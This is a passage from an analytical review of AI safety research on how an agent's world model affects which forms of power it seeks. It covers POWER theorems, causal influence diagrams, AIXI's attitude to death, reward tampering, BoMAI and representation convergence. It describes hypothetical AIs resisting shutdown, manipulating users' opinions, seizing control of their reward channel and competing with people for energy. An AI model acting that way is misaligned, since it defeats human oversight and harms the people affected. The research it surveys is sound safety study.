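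*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* offers a possible answer to Wang's doubts, though it appeared three years before her article. It accepts that people cannot predict in detail how superhuman AGIs would pursue power, but it still calls deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk, even if nobody can identify a specific path by which they would gain it. It gives two reasons to expect misaligned AGIs to gain power at people's expense. Many types of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and AGIs would want to stop people from switching them off, a reason Bales also gives.

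Both reasons depend partly on the AGI's world model. If the AGI gained military power, people would lose power, but it would gain military power only if it sought that or something else that led to it. The threat of shutdown gives it a reason to disempower people only if its model connects their actions with being shut down. The website AI that models only text might predict that the messages would stop, but not who might stop them. In one of the paper's scenarios, AGIs convince people that it is safe to deploy them widely and then use their positions to take control. To do this, they would also have to predict what would win people's trust.

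The paper's argument that caution should not wait for a specific path is a more convincing reply. If engineers have good evidence that a system seeks power but cannot tell what it will try to control, they also cannot tell which safeguards it needs. That is a reason for caution even though *b* may be low. But this argument doesn't answer Wang's question about which forms of power the system would pursue.

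Published debate about Wang's article has barely begun. The journal published the final version in February 2026, and in May 2026 Lingnan University listed one citation for it from Scopus, a large database of academic literature.

### Power that people gather for an AI

People could also give AI systems familiar forms of power. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, shares the worry about anthropomorphism but concentrates on goals and drives. He lists human traits that AI systems lack, including inherent mortality, a drive to reproduce and the need to compete for a mate. He also argues that today's leading language models serve the changing goals of millions of users and have no primary final goal, unlike the agents Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. He compares the way these models contain goals to the way a river contains water.

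Estep's main claim is that the people who control these systems pursue instrumental goals on the systems' behalf. Companies protect their models from attack and unauthorised access, guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and try to stop competitors from copying the models' abilities. They also improve the models' reasoning and efficiency, and acquire money, computing power and energy for them. This is close to Bostrom's list, except that the companies preserve the models and their instructions rather than final goals of the models' own. The companies do this for their own purposes, but Estep expects it to lead to a gradual and possibly complete transfer of control from people to AI. He cites one sign of how fast AI companies are delegating work, which is Anthropic's figure that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of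 May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

This affects Wang's argument because the people gathering these things have human world models. A company would buy chips even for an AI that had no concept of a chip. People can therefore expect AI systems to have familiar forms of power, even if nobody knows which forms the systems would pursue themselves. The two problems could also make each other worse. The AI that tracks K can do little harm with one server and a small account. But if it kept the website online so well that the museum gave it more machines and wider permissions every year, it would be much better able to control K.

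Estep's description of goals fits a chatbot that answers millions of separate questions better than an agent that works for days on one assignment, because the assignment can serve as the agent's final goal during that time. He also says less about what an AI would do against its controllers' wishes, since in his account the controllers initially decide what to give it. But he does show that an AI can end up with a great deal of power in familiar forms without having a human-like world model or seeking anything.

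### World model alignment

Value alignment means making an AI pursue what people want. Wang argues that world model alignment, making an AI's world model fit with that of humans, should also count as a core part of AI alignment. She thinks researchers have largely overlooked it compared with value alignment.

The website example shows why good values may not be enough. The museum could tell the AI that tracks K to keep the site online "without harming anyone". If the AI's model has nothing that corresponds to people, those words refer to nothing in it. Training might link them to a quantity that usually correlated with people's safety, such as a steady supply of electricity to homes. The AI could then follow the rule as it understood it and still cut off the hospital.

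A human-like world model is not enough either. Con artists understand their victims very well and still cheat them. Such a model could even make some dangers worse. If engineers added servers, money and staff to the world model of the AI that models only text, it would no longer confuse the website with reports about the website, and people could more easily predict what it would seek. But it would also know that the staff could replace it and that their decisions were worth influencing. Aligning its world model would thus give it the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires. This would replace some unfamiliar dangers with familiar ones, which are easier to guard against but make value alignment more urgent.

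Wang ends her article with questions for future research. Anyone who takes up her proposal has to decide how closely an AI's world model should match a human one, and whose it should match. An economist and a physicist may describe the same power station in different terms. People's models also contain mistakes, and a doctor would not want a diagnostic AI to share hers. Much of the benefit of AI comes from finding patterns that people miss, so requiring it to use only human concepts would reduce that benefit.

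A looser standard would let an AI use unfamiliar concepts as long as it could translate its plans into familiar ones. The AI that tracks K could keep using K, for instance, if it could also work out and report that a plan would leave a hospital without power. Its operators would still need to know that the report matched the model it used to choose its actions, because an AI might choose its plans in terms of K and leave out of the translation anything that had no human name.

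A model can also fit well in one respect and badly in another. The AI that believes it is in a simulation might agree with the staff about every fact concerning the museum and differ only in what it believes about its own situation, so questions about money, servers and people would reveal nothing unusual. Engineers could not safely correct this by training AI systems to believe they are never in a simulation, because developers do test them in simulated settings, where that belief would be false.

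## How a change in the model changes what is worth controlling

The museum's AI systems were imaginary, so they illustrate how an agent's world model could change what it seeks but don't prove that it would. Mathematical models of agents allow a stricter test, because one can keep the environment the same, change only how the agent represents it, and calculate whether different things become worth controlling.

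### The blog that nobody reads

In the small graph with four end states, a patient agent should go right under three-quarters of reward functions. That figure depends on what counts as a separate state, as a forum writer called Ofer pointed out to Turner. Suppose an agent describes every action it takes in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's contents. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because the blog entries differ. The graph is therefore a tree, and it is a regular tree if the agent has the same number of available actions at every step.

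Suppose the agent has two buttons, A and B. After shutdown the buttons do nothing, except that each press still adds a letter to the log. Three presses lead to eight possible logs from any starting point, and ten presses lead to 1,024. Each log belongs to a separate state with its own random reward. The tree of possible futures therefore has the same structure from the shutdown state as from any other, so all states have equal POWER, even though the log affects nothing else in the world. Neither button is more likely to be the best first press, since swapping the rewards of the tree's two halves turns any reward function that favours A into one that favours B.

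Turner once accepted this objection but came to think it was wrong. An agent's designers decide what information it receives and what actions it can take. Those decisions and the way the environment works fix the graph, so a critic can't redraw it at will. Turner's example is Pac-Man, where dying would be best for most reward functions if the "game over" state were really an enormous number of different states. For an agent that receives the game screen as its state, anyone can check the encoding and see that it isn't.

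Turner accepted the mathematics of the log. If the log is part of the state, a goal can reward any behaviour, for example by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with A, B, B and 0 otherwise. Most goals of this kind favour no particular form of power. But he thought people were unlikely to give an AI such goals. If the agent's goal ignores the log and depends only on the rest of the state, the original figures apply again, and three-quarters of reward functions favour going right.

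Ofer answered that a log can be a natural part of the environment. A security camera in the robot's room would record much the same information, and in many complicated environments an observer could work out everything the agent had done from the current state. Turner replied that once the robot is destroyed, its choices no longer affect the camera's recording, whereas the imaginary log keeps listing choices after the agent is gone. Turner's reply seems right for a real shutdown, because a computer that is off makes no choices. It is less convincing for confinement, because an agent locked in a box can still do many things that differ only in detail, and an encoding that records every detail makes the agent appear to have many options.

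Turner and Ofer also disagreed about a sales chatbot. Turner considered a version whose state is only the text exchanged so far, and whose next message always appears, whatever happens elsewhere. Nothing in the world can expand or reduce what this chatbot can write, so most goals about the text give it no reason to prefer messages that would help it take over anything. Ofer considered a state that records the position of every atom, including those of the customer and the bank. Turner agreed that POWER would change accordingly if such a state covered real chances to gain resources or to lose the ability to act.

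### Nine parking bays

Thorstad's Dreamland made shutdown optimal under most reward functions by adding new places to the world. Changing how the model encodes the world can have the same effect without adding any. Suppose going down means driving to a row of nine parking bays, where the robot stays off for good. The bays exist in every version of the example, and the three end states on the right don't change.

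| What the state records | Who picks the bay | Reward functions that favour going down |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the robot is off | Makes no difference | 1/4, or 25% |
| The bay the robot is in | The robot | 9/12, or 75% |
| The bay the robot is in | Staff, at random | 5/36, or about 14% |

In the middle row, the agent can tell the nine bays apart and choose among them, so the count is the same as with nine Dreamland states. The junction in front of the bays has a POWER of 9/10, compared with 3/4 for state 2.

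The last row shows why the agent must also be able to choose. If staff pick the bay at random, going down is worth the average of nine random rewards, *m*, which is usually close to 1/2. Going down is best only if all three rewards on the right fall below *m*, which has probability *m*³. The average of nine such rewards has mean 1/2 and variance 1/108, and its distribution is symmetric, so

E[m³] = (1/2)³ + 3 × (1/2) × (1/108) = 5/36

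Adding distinctions to the agent's model that it can see but not control makes shutdown less attractive, because averaging over them makes an excellent result less likely.

Splitting a state in this way makes no difference for a given goal unless the goal distinguishes between the parts. But the encoding determines which goals an agent can have and how many of them favour each action. The encoding matters most to a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goal and has to predict its actions by counting the goals that favour each one.

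Another commenter told Turner that he had only moved the arbitrary choice to an earlier stage, since someone still has to choose the encoding. An engineer could encode Pac-Man with three states for the start, the ghost and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then lead to one end state rather than thousands, so it would have no advantage. Turner replied that his theory doesn't need a single correct encoding. He said a forecaster should state the agent's likely architecture and the goals it would likely have given that architecture, and the prediction follows from these. He thought the choice of encoding would plausibly make little practical difference, but did not claim to have shown this.

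His reply makes the encoding a matter of fact, but this helps a forecaster only if they can find out what the encoding is. They can find it in the code of a game-playing program, but if an AI learns its own way of dividing up the world, the code fixes only the inputs. A robot with a camera receives a different image for every pattern of shadows, while its learned world model may treat thousands of those images as one situation. Turner noted that by "model" he meant the environment's graph, not the agent's internal picture of the world. If the agent's goal is about its learned categories, a forecaster has to count those categories, which are much harder to inspect than a game screen.

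### Drawing what affects what

Causal influence diagrams can single out a particular thing, such as people's opinions, as worth influencing, which counting states can't do. A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One node is the agent's decision, at least one is a utility that the agent tries to maximize, and the rest are other variables. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

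Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to separate two questions about a variable. Would the agent benefit from setting it, and can the agent's decision affect it? An instrumental control incentive requires a yes to both. In their definition, an agent has such an incentive on a variable *X* if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed,

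E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here *U* is the utility under the agent's actual decision. X_d is the value *X* would take under another decision, *d*, and U(X_d) is the utility if *X* takes that value while everything else follows from the actual decision. If the two averages differ, the decision's effect on *X* matters to the agent.

A diagram provably allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to a utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for at least one way of attaching numbers to the diagram.

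Their main example is a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for each click. One path in its diagram is

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

and a second arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. The user's later opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the system may have reason to change them. The user's original opinions don't. The system might benefit if those had been different, but no arrow leads to them from its decision.

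An example with invented numbers illustrates the definition. Suppose the system is rewarded for clicks and chooses between calm and angry posts. A user with their original opinions would click on 30 of every 100 calm posts, or 25 of every 100 angry ones. But angry posts make the user angrier, and an angrier user clicks on 50 of every 100 angry posts, so the system gets more clicks by showing angry posts. If it showed the same angry posts while the user's opinions stayed as calm posts would have left them, it would get 25 clicks instead of 50, so half its reward depends on having changed the user.

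Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing one part of the diagram. The system now receives its reward for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. In the example, predicted clicks for the original user are 30 for calm posts and 25 for angry ones, so the system shows calm posts. It still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, so it has reason to offer things the user would like.

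The redesign works only if the predictions are about the original user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on how many clicks each post would get if offered alone, so that its predictions don't reflect the effect of earlier posts. If the company retrained the model every night on that day's clicks and rewarded the system over several days, the incentive to change opinions would return, because posts would change opinions, opinions would change clicks, and clicks would change the next day's predictions. Even without that incentive, the system can still affect the user. If the original user would have clicked on gloomy news, the system will show it and may leave them gloomier, even though this doesn't increase its reward.

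The diagram describes the actual environment, which an agent may represent differently. How much this matters depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A system that learns by trial and error can learn to show angry posts because they earn clicks, even if it doesn't represent opinions. The museum's text-only AI could likewise influence staff it did not represent. But if a system plans with a world model that has no arrow from posts to opinions, it predicts 25 clicks for angry posts and chooses calm ones. Adding the arrow gives it a reason to influence people, even though its goal, the user and the posts haven't changed. For planners, the diagram directly supports Wang's view.

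Everitt and colleagues point out several limits. Their criterion shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so it can't rank influence over opinions against control of a server, for example. They analyse a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a diagram, and whoever draws the diagram has to know the relationships already. People who had never thought of a form of power, such as the quantity K in the museum example, would leave it out of their diagram.

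### Whether an agent avoids its own death

Even the value of survival, the most familiar item on the lists, can depend on an agent's model of itself. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates those weights as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

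The probabilities of everything an agent might observe next normally add up to 1, but AIXI's can add up to less. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the gap to the possibility that the interaction between agent and environment ends at some point.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. If AIXI assigns a 70% probability to seeing a green light after some action and 20% to seeing a red one, the remaining 10% is its estimated chance of death. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every step. The agent needs no explicit representation of death to behave this way,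 and its designers might not notice that it has an attitude to death.

Because death is implicitly worth 0, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change whether the agent avoids it. Suppose staying alive brings an average reward of 0.6 per step, so the agent prefers it to death. Now subtract 1 from every reward. In most reinforcement learning this changes nothing, because every option loses the same amount. But here staying alive brings −0.4 per step while death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. If its designers had represented death as an ordinary state with a reward of 0, that reward would also have fallen to −1, and the agent would still avoid death.

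The two theorems behind this example concern an agent that knows its true environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. The agent never takes that action if no reward is negative and some alternative is worth more than zero, and it always takes it if all rewards are negative. The theorems don't cover smaller risks. With positive rewards, an agent might well accept a 20% chance of death for a reward of 0.9 per step over a safe reward of 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72.

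Both agents have a reason to control their off switch, since the agent with positive rewards wants to keep people from using it and the agent with negative rewards wants to use it. They differ more over the other protections on Omohundro's list, such as backups and copies in other buildings, which are useful to the first agent and a nuisance to the second. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could become superintelligent. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. It might, for example, damage a power station to cut off its own supply.

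An agent that has to learn about its environment can also become wrongly confident that it is safe. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight at first to two hypotheses, one with a 10% chance of death each day and one with none. If it is alive after 10 days, Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the risky hypothesis to 0.9¹⁰ / (1 + 0.9¹⁰), or about 26%. After 30 days the weight is about 4%. This happens even if the risk is real, because only its own death could correct the agent, and it never observes that. Martin and colleagues prove that in the long run AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes. As the estimate falls, AIXI would have less and less reason to seek forms of power that protect it from that risk.

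AIXI comes to see a risk as harmless only after taking it and surviving, so this does not make it think it is immortal. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, it will always choose the safe one, learn nothing about the cliff, and go on believing that the jump might kill it.

Hutter later co-wrote the main objection to this, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which argues that the missing probability can just as naturally be read as total ignorance about what comes next. The paper draws on the theory of imprecise probability, which covers agents that can't give every event an exact probability. In a simple, cautious version, the agent counts the missing 10% as the worst outcome that could still happen. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that outcome is 0 at every step, the same as death. If they run from −1 to 0, it is −1 at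 every step, so the agent has no reason to seek it out, and the reversal from self-preservation to suicide disappears.

The result about reward ranges therefore depends on how one interprets a technical feature of an agent that nobody could build, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. But the same arithmetic holds for any agent that maximises the sum of its future rewards and treats shutdown as the point where rewards stop. Such an agent wants to survive only if it expects that sum to be above zero.

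### What the agent takes its reward to mean

A reward indicates that something went well, but the agent has to work out what. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent could conclude that sending the reward was itself what people wanted, and that no observation could prove it wrong.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" gives the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box solves the designers' problem of measuring what they care about, but the agent's past rewards still fit at least two hypotheses equally well. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it equals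 the number the camera sees. The names refer to how far each number is from the agent's own computations. Other models use a later point in the chain from the box to the agent, such as the number that passes down a particular wire.

The agent can test the first two by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which rules out the distal model. From then on, it has reason to control what the camera sees.

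In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions that lead from this uncertainty to disaster. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing when information is worth the effort of getting it. The proximal model must not start out vastly less plausible than the distal one. Experiments must require few resources. The agent must have some way to gain enough power to secure its reward. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent must be able to beat weaker opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

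Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while the alternative has to include a planet, a computer that simulates the game and a physical signal that someone could interfere with. A rational agent would not bother to test something so complicated, and moving pawns would give it hardly any means of doing so. The danger grows as an AI's work requires it to understand cameras, computers and people, because the proximal model then adds little to what it already represents. A richer world model, like the one that the museum's engineers might give their text-only AI, gives an AI more links in the chain that it could control.

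The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about the near future. Suppose that improving the world earns 0.7 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true, and the test uses up one step and earns nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model and *n* the number of steps it cares about. Without the test it expects 0.7*n*. With the test it expects (n − 1)(0.7 + 0.3p), so testing is worthwhile only if

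n > (0.7 + 0.3p) / 0.3p

If *p* is 10%, the agent should run the test once it cares about 25 steps or more. If *p* is one in a billion, it must care about more than two billion steps. So the less plausible the agent finds the proximal model, the more patient it must be for the test to be worth running.

The model the agent settles on determines which forms of power are useful to it. With the distal model, it gains by improving the world, although Cohen notes that it might still seek power to make sure the world stays good. If its reward instead came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, an agent with the distal model might well avoid taking over, since the person could object. An agent with the proximal model has no such reason to hold back. It needs control of the camera and of anyone who might move or repair the camera or switch the agent off.

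Cohen and Hutter add in The Decoder that the agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly safer from threats such as asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. It would then compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. An odd belief about a camera would thus lead the agent to seek two familiar forms of power, energy and control over people. This supports Bostrom's claim that agents with many different final goals would seek resources, but only for an agent with a long horizon and a real chance of winning that competition. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to a somewhat weaker agent, because people would switch off an AI that visibly tampered with its reward, and an agent that couldn't stop them would lose reward by tampering.

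The interviewers ask why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory so that the stored reward was always 1. Cohen answers that people could still shut the computer down the next day. An agent that thought its reward depended on a memory cell would therefore need to secure the machine that contained it. He also doubts that other AI systems could serve as guards. If they too want to control their rewards, the most advanced system could offer to secure all of their rewards forever, and the others would have no reason to refuse.

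An interviewer suggests teaching the agent that tampering doesn't count, by covering the camera a few times in training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replies that people would have to send the mark somehow, perhaps with a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such complications might make the proximal model too implausible to consider, and he would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

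### Whether agents pursue reward at all

The main objection is that a trained agent need not pursue reward. Turner also raised this objection against his own post on power-seeking, and he argues for it in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, for example, it would rather get the reward without eating than eat without getting the reward. He doubts that training would produce agents like this. One of Cohen's interviewers compares training to breeding from the best dog in each litter. The dogs get better at the task, but none of them needs to learn that anyone is selecting them.

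In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly according to the reward it received. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's argument clearly applies to AIXI, because it chooses every action by predicting reward.

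Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to master one new video game after another. It can't know in advance what each game requires, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. Whether or not we call that observation "reward", it guides the agent's choices, and the agent might learn to control it. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person unless it was trying to.

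The reply works well for agents that keep learning their task from a signal after training ends, but less well for a system that already has a settled goal from training, such as winning at chess. Cohen accepts that such systems are possible, but where Turner would say that the program wants to win, Cohen says it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He adds that only a very strong built-in bias could make it so sure. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour. The second and third views are therefore less distinct than they first appear, because the same agent can be described as having either an unusual goal or an unusual world model.

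### An agent with no use for the outside world

If beliefs about reward can create an incentive to seek power, different beliefs should be able to remove it. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) based a variant of AIXI on this idea, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

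BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the episode's rewards are settled before the operator gets out. A causal influence diagram of this setup has an arrow from the agent's actions to the outside world but none from the outside world to its reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, given one formal assumption, BoMAI's world model eventually reflects this, so BoMAI has no incentive to shape the outside world. They also prove that it learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes to show it what to try.

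This result depends on both the agent's goal and its world model. An agent that cared about later episodes could gain from what the operator did outside, however well it understood the door. An agent with BoMAI's short horizon could still plan for the outside world if it wrongly believed that events there affected its current reward. The proof also requires the box to stay sealed and the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment, which makes BoMAI far too demanding for any real computer. Cohen and colleagues tested their formal assumption empirically but did not prove it.

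The proof covers only what BoMAI believes in the long run, so it could still hold a dangerous false belief early on. An earlier account of the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), gives a reason to doubt that it would. The mentor can open the door early in a few episodes, and the agent will see that its rewards then stop. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there.

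## Whether capable AI systems will model the world as people do

BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world once its model predicts that nothing there can affect its reward. Most AI systems will not run in a sealed room, so what they seek will depend on what else their models contain. Wang doubts that those models would resemble human ones, but several researchers expect at least some resemblance because people and machines learn about the same world.

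### Natural abstractions

The physical world may favour some concepts over others, an idea that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he claims that for most systems, only a small part of the information about them matters far away. For example, a power station contains an astronomical number of atoms, but a household a hundred kilometres away notices little except the voltage and frequency of its supply. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. If he is right, a capable AI would probably have something close to the human concepts of electricity and computers, whatever its design.

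The hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that a capable AI would think in terms of K, the mixture of temperature, network traffic, grid load and office hours that one of the museum's imaginary AI systems tracked. An AI that only had to predict outages could manage with K alone. If it also had to predict disk failures, electricity prices and late invoices, it would need to track the four factors separately, because each affects different things. A concept like K is therefore most plausible in an AI with a narrow job.

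A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that different languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. An AI would presumably differ from people much more than people differ from each other. This objection seems stronger for concepts such as ownership and authority, which depend on human institutions, than for heat or electric current. Several familiar forms of power, including money and political influence, also depend on human institutions.

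*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work by three other researchers, separates the general hypothesis from his mathematical account of what makes an abstraction natural. It proves several of his theoretical results but criticises his research agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment. Proofs about an ideal abstraction cannot show what trained networks learn, so researchers also need to compare the networks themselves.

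### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough network can infer from them what that world is like.

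A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and tends to give similar vectors to inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten other pictures with the closest vectors in the vision model and the ten other captions with the closest vectors in the language model, then counted how many of these pictures and captions belonged together. The score is the average fraction that matched, so it is 1 if the two models always pick the same ten neighbours and about 0.01 if the models are unrelated and match only by chance.

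Better language models had representations that more closely matched those of vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented pictures more like one another.

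"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for why more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The more tasks a network must do well, the fewer representations will work. Larger networks are also better at finding the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. In one of the paper's examples, language models trained only on text place colours in roughly the arrangement that people perceive, with similar colours close together.

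Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only systems that do many tasks well. A special-purpose system might do better with shortcuts, or even with representations "detached from reality". Developers also often try to make AI systems reason like people, which could make today's systems resemble people and each other even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### How well the hypothesis has held up

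Some of the best evidence for a shared structure comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a program that learns to translate one text model's vectors into another's without examples of the same text represented by both. This could not work if the two models organised meaning in unrelated ways.

In one test, the program translated vectors from the text model GTR to another, E5. For questions and Wikipedia answers like those it had trained on, the translated vector was closer to the right text than to any of about 8,000 others in 84% of cases, compared with 53% for tweets and 1% for hospital records. Translation between two other models, GTE and Stella, worked every time on all three kinds of text, but those models' vectors were already similar. The results suggest that text models share a good deal of structure, at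 least on familiar material. They are weaker evidence that an AI with a very different design or training data would share it.

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Wider networks use longer vectors, which can inflate some measures of similarity by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, so researchers who report only the best-matching pair of layers are more likely to find a good match by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for both effects by shuffling the pictures and captions many times and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produce.

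On one common measure of overall structure, this correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbours for a car because there are few other cars to choose from. In a collection of 15 million, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. The agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in the smaller collection to 0.008 in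 the larger one. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the fall.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. For example, a tick perceives heat and a bat perceives echoes.

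Studies disagree about whether newer models are still converging. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent improvements on reasoning tests no longer brought closer agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Mathematics scores did not correlate significantly with agreement.

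With better captions, agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise argues that noise in captions weakens measured agreement. But Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result concerns the same broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found that lengthening captions beyond about 100 to 250 words didn't help further.

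If these results extend to the things an AI might want to control, the AI would probably have concepts of power stations, computers and people roughly like ours, but might organise the details of each very differently. It is very uncertain whether the results extend that far, since the experiments mostly compare machines with each other and use pictures of ordinary scenes.

Similarity scores also can't fully show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. Suppose a number inside the museum's AI rises whenever a hospital has electricity, and the nearby street lamps always have electricity when the hospital does, and only then. The correlation can't show whether the number represents the hospital, the lamps or either one. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in a task. For example, researchers could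 check whether the AI's plans change when only the hospital would lose power.

### Training on human text

Training pushes language models more directly toward human concepts, because they learn from what people write. To predict the next words of an overdue invoice, a model has to track how people use words like "payment" and "deadline". To predict manuals and news reports, it has to track how they use "off switch" and "power cut". The museum's AI, which learned only from electrical and network measurements, is therefore quite unlike today's language models.

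A language model may know a concept without using it to plan. It might explain well what a hospital is and still choose its actions using some other quantity that worked better in training. Developers often train language models further by rewarding successful results, and a reward for keeping a website online does not require the model to think about the website in human terms.

Whether AI systems will keep resembling each other also depends on why they do now. Koepke et al. say broad agreement is expected because the models' internet data overlaps. If the resemblance comes mainly from human data, it could weaken as AI systems learn more from their own experiments and from each other. If it comes from the structure of the world, as Wentworth and Huh et al. think, it should survive that change. Experiments on models that all learned from human-made data can't easily separate these explanations.

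### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent's ability can also reveal something about its world model, whatever data it learned from. *General agents contain world models* proves this for environments with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, can see which state it is in, and acts on goals it is given rather than a fixed reward.

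A goal can be to reach a particular state immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either complete a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent does not have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem says that if the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

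|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent performs perfectly on goals up to depth 51, and at most 0.01 if it does so up to depth 5,001. Even if the agent had a failure rate of 0.9 at the greater depth, the error would be at most about 0.03. An agent therefore can't be good at a wide range of long tasks without having learned how its environment works.

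### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof includes a method for recovering the world model without looking inside the agent. An investigator gives the agent a series of either-or goals and watches which alternative it pursues.

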